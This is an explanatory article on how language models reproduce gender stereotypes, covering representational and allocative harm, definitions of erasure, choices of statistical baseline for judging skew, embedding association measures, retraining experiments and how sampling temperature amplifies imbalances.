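# How gender stereotypes in language models erase people from roles and reinforce assumptions about them

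## What representational harm means

Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group of people or leaves them out. Allocative harm, also called allocational harm, comes from withholding a job, loan, service or other good from members of a group. Researchers apply both terms to many kinds of software, including search engines, image taggers and credit scoring. Language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and writing assistants, can cause either kind of harm.

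Suppose a user asks a language model for a short story about a nurse and a surgeon on a night shift, and the model makes the surgeon a man who takes a risky decision and the nurse a woman who comforts the patient. Any harm the story does is representational, because it comes from how the story portrays women and men rather than from anyone losing a job or a loan. If a hospital ran the same model over applications for surgical training, and the model scored women below men with equal records, the harm would be allocative, because those women would lose a chance at a post.

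A decision can also cause representational harm without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an algorithm that labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. There is no allocative harm because the applicant gets the money, but there may be representational harm if the label is wrong and makes the applicant think less of themselves.

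Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem with Bias*. Crawford presented it to machine-learning researchers in a keynote the same year. Gizmodo reported her remark that stereotypes of black criminality are "problematic even if it is outside of a hiring context". Crawford was criticizing the habit of looking for bias only where a machine helps make decisions, such as whom to hire.

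Allocative harms are easier to count than representational ones. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harms as immediate and bounded in time, and representational harms as long processes that shape beliefs and attitudes and often cause allocative harms. That causal link is plausible, but researchers have often assumed it without testing it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one paper in six named a representational harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant allocative one, usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering, and many of these never measured the effect. Two years later, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, found that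 researchers still rarely benchmarked the real-world disparities that model-written text produces, and proposed an easier test in the meantime of whether a model performs equally well for different groups. They expected gaps in performance to lead to harm later.

### Gender stereotypes in psychology

A gender stereotype is a shared belief that women or men typically have, or should have, certain traits or roles. Psychologists group most of the traits into agentic ones, which concern achievement and independence, and communal ones, which concern warmth and care. People stereotypically associate agentic traits with men and communal traits with women. The surgeon in the story is agentic and the nurse is communal.

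Social role theory, the usual account of gender stereotypes, holds that people form these beliefs by seeing who does what. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, note that registered nurse, schoolteacher and secretary are the three most common occupations for women in the United States. People see women in caring jobs and infer that women are caring. They then apply that belief about the group to individuals, and can be wrong about them. A 2019 review, *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, adds that stereotypes affect how people judge others whether or not the stereotypes are accurate.

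Stereotypes about women have changed, though unevenly. Hentschel and colleagues had 628 Americans describe men, women or themselves. Both men and women described women as more communal. Male raters generally saw women as less agentic than men, while female raters saw women as less assertive but equally independent and equally able to lead. Both sexes rated women and men as equally competent at getting things done. The sample came from an online work platform, so it does not represent the country. However, *The Cinderella Complex*, a study of films and books, cites a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 16 American opinion polls between 1946 and 2018, in which women's perceived competence rose while their perceived agency stayed low. A story about a brilliant woman who waits for a man to take charge would fit that pattern, so checking whether a text makes women look capable is a poor test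 for stereotyping.

Descriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what women and men are like, and prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what they ought to be like. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, explains that people tend to be surprised when someone violates a descriptive stereotype, but respond to violations of a prescriptive one with anger and sometimes a penalty, which psychologists call backlash. A woman who acts dominant may seem competent to an employer and still lose the job because the employer dislikes her. Men who show weakness also face backlash.

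Koenig asked 348 people across three American samples to rate, from 1 to 9, how desirable various traits were in males and females of different ages. Respondents thought women should be communal and avoid dominance. They thought men should be agentic, independent, masculine in appearance and interested in science and technology, and should avoid being weak, emotional, shy or feminine in appearance. Overall, the prescriptions for boys and men were stronger and more numerous than those for girls and women. So a model that never writes about a male nurse, or that advises a boy against crying, repeats a stereotype that constrains boys and men.

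Stereotypes can also be flattering. In 1996 the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske separated hostile sexism, which is openly negative towards women, from benevolent sexism. *The development of ambivalent sexism*, a 2024 review, describes benevolent sexism as patronising attitudes that both women and men often see as positive but that still reinforce women's subordinate status. *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion* gives a sample questionnaire item, "Women should be cherished and protected by men". As an example of the harm, it says that people who think women are purer than men also hold them more responsible for sexual conduct. Software that scores text as positive or negative would not flag a sentence like the questionnaire item.

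### How a language model produces text

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. Most of the text comes from the web, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the people who wrote it do not know it is used this way. If "surgeon" appears near "he" more often than near "she", the model can learn an association, which here means a statistical link between gender and a role or trait. An association can exist in a model without showing in ordinary output.

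Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer in a certain manner, a stage called post-training. Workers rank alternative outputs, and the rankings push the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Ziems and colleagues note that the values behind the rankings often come from a project manager or a client, not from the workers themselves. Post-training can change which associations appear in the model's answers and in which direction they run.

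When the model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Suppose that after "The surgeon picked up" the model gives "his" 70% and "her" 30% (these figures are invented and ignore every other word). If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 70 stories in 100 will have a male surgeon. If it always picks the most probable token, all 100 will. The choice also affects the rest of the story, because each later word depends on the words before it.

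The same process can produce decisions. A recruiter can restrict the model's reply to "interview" or "reject" and act on whichever is more probable. The recruiter then rejects the candidate whether the probability of "reject" is 51% or 99%.

### What makes a depiction harmful

Researchers agree more readily that the nurse story could be harmful than they agree on why. The disagreement matters because the reason determines what someone must show before calling a model's output harmful.

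*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who says the words "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the effect may be that a guest passes the salt, or passes the pepper instead. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing (failing to recognise a group or a socially important difference) as things a system does with words, and harm as an effect of doing them. They hold that the meaning of a model's output depends on how a human reader interprets it, and they do not attribute intentions to the model.

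For Corvi and colleagues, a harm is representational if it results in entrenchment, the further cementing of a hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. An output causes allocative harm if it helps to distribute jobs or loans in line with the hierarchy, sometimes only after a human reviewer has acted on it. Mentioning a group is not enough for entrenchment. They give the example of a sentence observing that gay people may face discrimination at work, which brings a hierarchy to mind without cementing it. By that reasoning, a story in which a patient mistakes a woman surgeon for a nurse, and she corrects him, is not harmful merely because it contains the stereotype.

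Corvi and colleagues hold that a system entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment it produces the text, since reproducing a stereotype is what reinforces the hierarchy. An investigator can therefore establish entrenchment by checking whether outputs describe a group stereotypically or prescribe how its members should behave. This check cannot show whether the hierarchy is any stronger afterwards. Corvi and colleagues also count changes in readers' beliefs and feelings as effects, and detecting those requires studies of people. They make this point about one proposed harm, a loss of people's ability to take part in public debate, which they would measure by observing behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

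The nurse story also fits awkwardly into Corvi and colleagues' framework. No sentence in it claims that surgeons are men. One such story is unremarkable, but a thousand of them with hardly any women surgeons would be a problem. The researchers acknowledge that their framework covers single occurrences, not distributions, and leave the extension to later work.

Chien and Danks propose defining representational harm as changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may result in harm to someone, and treating behaviour as a sign that such changes have occurred. Nearly all the existing definitions they surveyed point instead to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. In their view, these definitions mistake the effects of the harm for the harm itself. The definitions also assume that people who encounter a negative picture of a group will accept it. One of Chien and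 Danks's examples is a narrowing of the options a person considers. Male nurses face questions about their competence and their masculinity, and a boy who absorbs those doubts may never consider nursing, which a study of hiring would miss because he would never apply.

Evidence for this view has to come from readers. Chien and Danks list existing psychological questionnaires that could supply it, and work through a case in which a user chats with a language model about soccer. The model's replies are informative but biased, and nothing is withheld from the user. To find out whether the user's sense of their own ability has suffered, a researcher might use a four-item scale of perceived competence or a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. Chien and Danks acknowledge that a questionnaire measures low self-esteem but not the damage it does, and that surveying users after every conversation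 would annoy them and skew the sample. In practice, researchers may have to use behaviour as a proxy.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Chien and Danks observe that an effect too small to matter for one person's decision to apply for a job may matter a great deal across a group. If reading stereotyped stories lowered the share of readers who apply for a certain job from 10% to 9.9%, a million readers would send in 1,000 fewer applications. An experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Finding no effect among a few hundred volunteers can rule out large effects but provides little evidence about ones this small.

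But Chien and Danks also caution that an association between a group and something unfavourable is not always objectionable. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and that description could help people design better policy. Similarly, most nurses are women, and a story with a woman nurse may simply reflect that. To call the pattern skewed, a critic needs a baseline, meaning a distribution or a body of text to compare the output with. Equal shares, employment statistics and human writing are all possible baselines, and the same thousand stories can be skewed relative to one but not another.

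A different line of thought holds that a demeaning depiction wrongs people whatever follows from it. The clearest philosophical resources for this view come from *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), which follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. One can occur without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring algorithm at Company A rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group. The applicant never wanted to work there and happily takes a job at Company B. The rejection is unjust even though it sets back none of the applicant's interests.

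But that example, like the paper's other examples of a wrong without a harm, concerns a decision. The argument applies to the nurse story only if people also have a claim against being depicted in certain ways. The philosopher Anna Lauren Hoffmann's idea of dignitary harm, an affront to a person's self-respect, gives some support to this premise. Feinberg's own account gives it less support, since he classed many hurt feelings as offences, which are unpleasant but harmless unless they impede an interest. Diberardino and colleagues also remark that an earthquake cannot wrong anybody, although a builder who ignored the risk can. If a model is more like the earthquake, then the company that built it or whoever put it to use committed the wrong.

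Someone who takes this position must describe the text and its context accurately, argue that the depiction is unjust, and identify who is answerable for it. They do not need an experiment on readers. Blodgett and colleagues similarly urge researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", but their reason, that language helps to maintain social hierarchies, is a claim about effects, though slow and diffuse ones.

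Even an agreed definition would not settle what developers should do. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified four types of representational harm in systems that label images, and showed that attempts to reduce some may conflict with attempts to reduce others.

### From association to society

The path from a model to society begins with an association in the model. Researchers can look for it with an internal measure, which tests the model's representations or word probabilities. The model then produces a text or a decision, which researchers can capture with a behavioural measure by giving the model a task. The text or decision may affect a person, as when a reader comes to doubt women surgeons or an applicant loses a post. Such changes in someone's beliefs, choices or circumstances are downstream outcomes. Over years they may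 add up to an effect on society, such as a change in how many women train as surgeons. They may also alter the writing that developers use to train later models, which would create a feedback loop.

Each step can fail to lead to the next. Post-training may stop a model from expressing an association it has learned, a stereotyped story may not affect its reader, and small effects on individuals may cancel out. Definitions of harm also place it at different steps. For those who regard a demeaning depiction as a wrong in itself, the text is enough, and Corvi and colleagues already find entrenchment there. For Chien and Danks, harm requires a change in somebody's mind. Allocative harm requires a decision with consequences, and it can affect people who never use a model. Ziems and colleagues mention the patient whose doctor writes clinical notes with a model's help.

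## When leaving people out counts as erasure

Erasure means omitting a group, or playing it down, compared with a better alternative. Omission alone is not enough. A story about a male surgeon may have no woman surgeon in it, but it probably has no dentist in it either, and that doesn't count as erasing dentists. Anyone who accuses a model of erasure therefore has to say what it should have written instead, and why that would have been better.

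Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, break the accusation into six components (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling language):

- The **target** is whoever or whatever the critic believes the system erased. It can be a group, one person, a dialect, a topic or a history.
- The **object of analysis** is the thing the critic examines, such as a summary or a set of stories.
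- The **background conditions** are social or historical patterns that the critic thinks it wrong to reproduce.
- The **base knowledge** is the information that the output ought to reflect.
- The **alternative** is an output that reflects the same base knowledge but does less to reproduce the background conditions.
- The **de-emphasis** is whatever makes the target less prominent in the output than in the alternative.

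The main example is a news summary which reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The alternative is to say that police officers shot and killed him. The base knowledge is the original article, and the background condition is the news media's habit, documented by press critics, of playing down police violence. Although the summary mentions an officer, it erases the officers' role because the wording hides who did the shooting.

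A summary can also leave out details about people without erasing them. Liu and colleagues discuss an article about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed tourists. The article gives the nationalities of several victims and describes the suspects as southern European, but a machine-written summary omits these details. A summary could easily have included them, but Liu and colleagues declined to call the omission erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern that it would continue. They were also unsure whether including the details would make the summary better.

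### What earlier definitions leave open

Liu and colleagues also searched the literature up to May 2025 and found nine papers on language technology that define or measure erasure as a harm. The component most often missing was the alternative. The papers rarely described a better output, so Liu and colleagues often had to infer one from the measurement methods.

The papers were often vague about background conditions. Most say that erasure reinforces something like "existing power structures", but they do not always say who has power over whom. This makes it hard to judge whether a measurement fits the harm. For instance, Schwöbel and colleagues (2023) measured the probability a model gives each country's name after words such as "I live in", and compared it with that country's share of the world's English speakers. By this standard, if a tenth of English speakers lived in India, the model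 should give India a probability of 10%. Liu and colleagues ask why English speakers are the right population to compare with, rather than, say, the people who use the model. They also cannot tell whether the test detects the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them.

Base knowledge is hardest to determine when the task is open-ended. One group of researchers had models write stories about a Muslim woman going shopping. Liu and colleagues point out that such a story could be meant to reflect a typical Muslim woman's shopping trip or any Muslim woman's, and that different stories would be acceptable in each case. A request for a story about a nurse has the same ambiguity. Always making the nurse a woman is reasonable if the user wants a typical American nurse, but it leaves out many people if any nurse will do.

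Most of the nine papers look for erasure in patterns across many outputs. Liu and colleagues accept that this is sometimes necessary, but they encourage researchers to look for cases where a single output is enough to show erasure, as with the police summary.

### Women surgeons and male nurses

Suppose a user asks a model for 1,000 short stories about a surgeon and 1,000 about a nurse, without mentioning gender. Hardly any of the surgeons are women, and hardly any of the nurses are men. Here is one way to fill in the six components.

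| Component | Stories about surgeons | Stories about nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Women who are surgeons | Men who are nurses |
| Object of analysis | The 1,000 surgeon stories | The 1,000 nurse stories |
| Background conditions | Barriers to women in surgery, and the belief that women lack the authority for it | The belief that caring is not a man's job, and doubts about men who do it |
| Base knowledge | Women work as surgeons | Men work as nurses |
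| Alternative | A set with more women surgeons | A set with more male nurses |
| De-emphasis | Women seldom have the surgeon's role | Men seldom have the nurse's role |

In 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 25.9% of the country's 73,000 surgeons and 87.3% of its 3.5 million registered nurses. That is about 19,000 women surgeons and 448,000 male nurses. With more than twenty male nurses for every woman surgeon, the nurse stories leave out far more people in absolute terms.

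The background conditions are harder to establish. The employment share shows that women are scarce in surgery, but not why. A critic would need evidence that something keeps them out, such as discrimination in training or promotion. For nurses, the critic could point to the doubts about male nurses that Chien and Danks describe, and to Koenig's evidence on how people think men ought to behave. Both cases can be argued, but I don't expect them to be equally strong, because a belief that puts men off a job is different from a barrier that stops women who want one.

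Either accusation can also fail because of what the user asked for. If the user asked for stories about "a nurse and her patients", the user chose to make the nurse a woman. No single story in either set would support a charge of erasure by itself, because one male surgeon could appear in any alternative that includes some men.

That leaves the alternative. "More women" is too vague to test, and the number a critic chooses can reverse the verdict.

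### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 350 of the 1,000 surgeons are women (an invented figure). If the baseline is equal shares, there should be 500, so the set is 150 women short and, given suitable background conditions, erases women. If the baseline is the official employment share of 25.9%, there should be 259, so the same set has 91 more women than expected and 91 fewer men.

Another problem with the employment baseline is that it can support a charge of erasure against a model that exaggerates the existing imbalance, but not against one that copies it. Liu and colleagues' definition requires an alternative that does less than the output to reproduce the background conditions. If those conditions are barriers to women in surgery, a set with 259 women cannot be the better alternative to one with 350, though it could be the better alternative to one with 50.

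Some critics object to models that copy the real shares of men and women in each role. *Blaming the biased bot?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a moral choice between models that represent society as it is and models that help to change it. Equal shares suit the second aim and are simple. By that standard, however, nearly every model is biased, because an unbiased one would have to produce an even split in every occupation. The right split is also less obvious for groups such as races, where a model that gives a few broad categories equal space may match no real population.

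*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) scored ten older models, which fill in a blank in a sentence, against both baselines. The researchers hid the gendered word in thousands of sentences about people's jobs and recorded the probability each model gave words such as "she" or "the uncle". A model met the equal-shares baseline for an occupation if each gender had at least 45%. It met the employment baseline if it put the occupation in the same category as the national statistics did (mostly women, mostly men or balanced).

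The larger version of RoBERTa met the equal-shares standard for none of the British occupations and the employment standard for 34.56% of them. All the occupations that met the employment standard were ones in which most workers are women. Since the model treated no occupation as balanced and matched none of the mostly male ones, it must have linked even roofers and bricklayers to women. A model that assigned every job to women would get the same kind of score. An overall match with employment statistics is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects the workforce, unless the match holds for mostly male and mostly female occupations separately.

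Employment figures also have limits. They differ between countries, and In-Mind warns that models trained mostly on American data may treat American patterns as a global default. They also change over time. *Men make up larger share of nursing workforce as demand remains strong* (Wells, 2026) reports that men's share of American registered nurses, practical nurses and nurse practitioners combined rose from 7% in 2002 to nearly 12% in 2023. Even the current figures are less exact than they look. The 2025 averages omit October, when a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data, and surgeons are a small group for a household survey to measure. No comparable figures exist for traits such as courage or kindness.

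A model could also learn the employment shares perfectly and still make every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman, if the software always picks the most probable word. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) address this sort of problem in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, where they say that a group's relative size should not inappropriately affect its prominence. They note that women surgeons exist in the United States, though they are a minority, and say that representation of them should persist "independent of statistical presence". This standard concerns coverage rather than proportion. A set with 350 women surgeons would seem to meet it and a set with none would fail, but Dev and colleagues don't say how many would be enough.

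People's perceptions are another possible baseline. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about 106 occupations and compared the main characters with both labour statistics and people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seemed. The median occupation was 47.3% male in the statistics and 56.5% male in the ratings. The stories had a smaller share of male main characters than either baseline. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the choice of baseline changed only the size of the gap, which averaged 19 percentage points against the statistics and 24 against the ratings.

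Ratings like these are useful for checking whether a model repeats a stereotype, but they make a poor target, because a set of stories that matched them would also match the stereotype. The ratings Chen and colleagues used also date from 2003, and perceptions may have changed since.

Human writing is a better baseline for finding out what a model adds. In a study that Liu and colleagues review, Venkit and colleagues (2025) compared over a thousand model-written descriptions of imaginary people with self-descriptions by 141 Americans. They found that the models covered a narrower range of themes when describing minorities. The comparison depends on whose writing the researchers collect, and this sample limits the conclusion to the United States. If a critic compared the surgeon stories with published novels, they might find that novelists seldom write about women surgeons either. The model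 would then have passed on the imbalance without adding to it.

For summaries and translations, the source document is a more secure baseline than any of these. Liu and colleagues describe a news article about a white man charged with a hate crime for hitting another man with a bottle after telling him that a bar was "not for blacks". The machine-written summary called the victim white. The article alone is enough to reveal the error, without population statistics. Similarly, if a hospital report says that Dr Maria Silva performed an operation and a summary refers to the surgeon as "he", that one output is enough to show that the summary has removed a woman. But as the Edinburgh case shows, a source document establishes only what the summary omitted, and the critic still has to explain why the omission matters. An open-ended story has no source document to compare it with.

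Each of these baselines suits a different question, so a finding that women or men are "missing" means little until the researcher says which baseline it uses. When a study reports the raw share, readers can compare it with whichever baseline they think appropriate.

### Can men be erased?

Corvi and colleagues define an erasing act as one that disempowers a social group, or individuals because they belong to it, by presenting a harmful social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. They use "disempower" to mean dismissing, censoring or ignoring people in a way that deprives them of power. Their example is a sentence denying that bisexuality is real. A shortage of men in stories about nurses does not obviously meet this definition, because men keep their place in the wider gender hierarchy when a model writes another nurse as a woman.

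The case for this narrower definition is that it ties erasure to injustice. Without a condition like this, the Edinburgh summary and most short lists would count as erasure. A critic could also equate a small shortfall of men in one occupation with a long history of keeping women out of another.

Liu and colleagues support the distinction with an example they came across on social media in 2024. A user had asked ChatGPT and Claude to list three female researchers in deep learning, and both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Liu and colleagues conclude that the lists erased women, because Bengio took a place that should have gone to a woman, and women already face discrimination in science. They found it harder to argue that the mistake erased Bengio's gender, because they knew of no harmful pattern of such mistakes for it to continue.

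Broader definitions of erasure do not mention disempowerment. Dev and colleagues define it as a "lack of adequate representation" of the people in a social group, whether deliberate or accidental. Gallegos and colleagues (2024), in a survey of bias in language models that Liu and colleagues quote, define it as the "omission or invisibility of the language and experiences of a social group". Men are a social group, so a thousand stories about nurses with no men in them fit these definitions, because they leave out the 448,000 men who do the job.

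The argument for counting any group's omission as erasure, even a dominant group's, is that a group can hold power in society and still be a doubted minority in a particular occupation. A boy who reads only about female nurses may conclude that nursing is not for him, just as a girl who reads only about male surgeons may conclude that surgery is not for her. This approach also lets a researcher report an omission without first deciding which groups are dominant.

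However, the broader definitions are less neutral than they sound. Dev and colleagues assume that a group's vulnerability to harm depends on whether it is dominant, and they want measures of erasure to start from a hypothesis about which group is at risk. Gallegos and colleagues treat bias as arising from unequal power. Someone who uses either definition to argue that a model erases men is leaving out an assumption behind it.

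Even Corvi and colleagues' definition could cover the erasure of male nurses in some cases. It applies to individuals as well as groups, and their taxonomy includes denying that members of a group with a certain characteristic exist. "I've never met any male nurses" fits this pattern. They also recognise hierarchies within a workplace, and a critic might show that men have lower standing in some nursing teams. But applying the definition to sets of stories would still mean extending it beyond single utterances.

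Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure is the broadest. Any pattern that a critic has reason to think undesirable can serve as a background condition, even if it doesn't concern a social group. In their example, colleagues routinely overlook an employee's contributions, and an automatic meeting summary then leaves that employee out. If that employee can be a target of erasure, men who work as nurses can be too.

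Leaving people out may also harm someone other than the people left out. Liu and colleagues give the example of colonial histories that omit the colonising states, which they say harms Indigenous communities rather than those states. Likewise, stories without male nurses could harm women by presenting care as women's work.

Men can be erased, but the claim is much stronger for some roles than for others. For nurses, a critic can name a stereotype that discourages men and show that the stories repeat it. If a model made most of its lawyers women, men would fall short of their employment share, but it would be harder to identify a harmful pattern that the stories continued. A critic could accurately call that result "under-representation relative to employment" instead of erasure.

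### Who is missing from a two-gender count

All the figures above divide people into women and men, which leaves out non-binary people. Touileb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that the national statistics they used record only two genders. With such a baseline, the expected number of non-binary surgeons is zero, so a set of stories with none appears to leave nobody out.

How researchers classify characters can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues used software that infers gender from a character's name, and excluded the few names it rated almost exactly neutral. A non-binary surgeon called Maria would count as a woman, and one with an ambiguous enough name would be left out of the results. The software was nearly 99% accurate on a hand-labelled sample, but that figure measures only how well it assigned the researchers' chosen labels, not whether those labels were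 enough.

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, a separate 2021 paper led by Sunipa Dev, treats obscuring non-binary identities as erasure even when it is accidental. The researchers found that the models' representations of "he" and "she" were close to words with related meanings, while the pronouns "xe" and "ze" were close to acronyms and Polish words. They also proposed that erasure could become a cycle in which models learn from text that omits non-binary people, readers take the models' output as authoritative, and writers then leave non-binary characters out of new work.

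A critic can compare a system's output with a better alternative even if the system could not produce that alternative. Liu and colleagues give the example of software that can label people only as male or female. A critic can still compare its output with a wider set of labels. For the surgeon stories, this would mean recording how each text describes its characters, including those whose gender it never states, before deciding which baseline to apply.

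## How gender associations pass from training text into output

When a language model writes a story about an engineer and calls the engineer "he", the pronoun comes from patterns the model learned from its training text. Later steps can strengthen or reverse these patterns.

### Engineers in the training text

The simplest way to look for the association is to collect sentences that contain a word such as "engineer", then count how many also contain a word for a man, such as "he" or "father", and how many contain a word for a woman. *How far can bias go?* (2024) applies this method to 220 occupations in Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens used to train an open model called OLMo. Searching all of Dolma was impractical, so the researchers used 100,000 documents for each occupation.

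Counts of how often gendered words appear near occupations contain a lot of noise. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a link between men and doctors even though it doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. "She married an engineer" would likewise count as a link between women and engineers.

People mention a worker's gender when it seems unusual and leave it out when they expect readers to assume it, so text also doesn't reflect how many men and women do each job. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Anyone who counted only those two phrases would conclude that nurses are mostly men. For the same reason, "female engineer" could easily outnumber "male engineer" in text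 where nearly all the engineers are men.

*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) counts how often words such as "female" or "masculine" modify an occupation in Wikipedia and on Reddit. The researchers dropped "nonbinary" from the analysis because it modified an occupation only 40 times in Wikipedia and 101 times on Reddit. A model trained on that text would have very few examples of non-binary engineers to learn from.

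### From text to geometry

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. The numbers work like the coordinates of an arrow, and words that occur in similar surroundings get arrows that point in similar directions. If writers use "engineer" in the same sort of passage as "he", the two arrows end up close together.

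The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The embedding association score for a word *w* compares its closeness to men's words with its closeness to women's:

score(*w*) = mean cosine between *w* and the men's words − mean cosine between *w* and the women's words

Here is an example with invented cosines and only two words for each gender.

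| Word | he | man | she | woman | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.24 − 0.43 = −0.19 |

A positive score means the word is closer to the men's words. The score has no natural unit, so it is useful mainly for comparing one word with another. A score of 0.14 does not mean that 14% more engineers are men.

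The score comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2017. They used eight words for each gender and an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Men's names were closer to words like "salary" and "office", and women's names to words like "wedding" and "relatives", which matched the results of reaction-time tests on people. For 50 occupations, including engineer, they also divided each score by the spread of that word's cosines and compared the result with American employment figures for 2015. The association with women's words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women.

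So an embedding can recover a good deal about who does which job from text alone, despite the reporting habits, though how much it recovers varies. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes another team's comparison, in which the correlation with employment was 0.50 for an embedding built from Google News.

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same for nine other pairs such as "woman" and "man", and extracted the direction that the ten differences had most in common. A word's position along this direction can be used to measure its gender association. When they used only the difference between "she" and "he", the occupations at the "she" end included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those at the "he" end included philosopher, architect and financier. "Nurse" was closer to "she" even though "male nurse" is a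 more common phrase than "female nurse", because the embedding draws on all the contexts in which a word occurs.

Researchers have found that gender affects how close ordinary words are to each other in a word embedding. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their calculation gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Deleting "he" and "she" from an embedding would therefore leave much of the association in place.

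In current models, a word's representation changes with the sentence around it, but the same geometry still applies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) uses the same kind of word pairs to find a gender direction in models such as Llama 3.1. It then measures how far a person's first name moves along that direction when the sentence mentions an occupation, and how much the probability of the word "female" changes. Such measures may not predict what a model goes on to write.

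### Changing the text and training again

Two teams edited training text and repeated part of the training to test directly whether the text causes a model's gender associations, because a correlation between the two doesn't prove causation.

In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% of training for models of four sizes, using the same text in the same order but with every masculine pronoun made feminine. The retrained models favoured stereotyped pronouns less often. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. However, the swap changed every masculine pronoun, whether or not the text mentioned a job nearby, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from a weaker link between men and certain jobs and how much from a general shift towards "she".

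Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change to the training text. They tested two versions of OLMo 2 on sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked which person the pronoun meant. The models answered more accurately when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The researchers then found documents mentioning the occupations with this accuracy gap, swapped the pronouns in those documents only, and retrained the models on that stretch of text. They repeated each run three times, and did the same with the original text for comparison. The gap shrank in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations.

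This is good evidence that pronouns in documents about an occupation help create the association, though Nadkarni and colleagues make clear that these pronouns are not the only cause. The edited stretch was also short, so the models retained whatever they had learned from earlier text.

Other evidence suggests that counting word pairs cannot fully explain these associations. In AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), Catarina Belém describes tests of 28 models on sentences whose words have almost no correlation with gender in the training text. All 28 still showed gender preferences, including some that a list of stereotyped occupations would not predict. Most gave "We appreciate that he's here" a much higher probability than the same sentence with "she", but favored "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous vacations.

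### From probabilities to words

Suppose that after training, a model assigns a probability of 60% to "he" and 40% to "she" as the next word in a story about an engineer (these figures are invented). Ordinary sampling keeps that split, so about 60 of every 100 engineers will be men.

Many applications first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives about 69% and 31%.

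| Setting | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 1 (ordinary sampling) | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Top answer only | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, and only the way the software picks words differs. The same arithmetic applies when a model's top answer is a decision about a person.

Some software also discards improbable words before it samples. One common rule keeps only the most probable words, stopping once their combined probability reaches, say, 90%. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the rule keeps both, but at 95% and 5% it removes "she".

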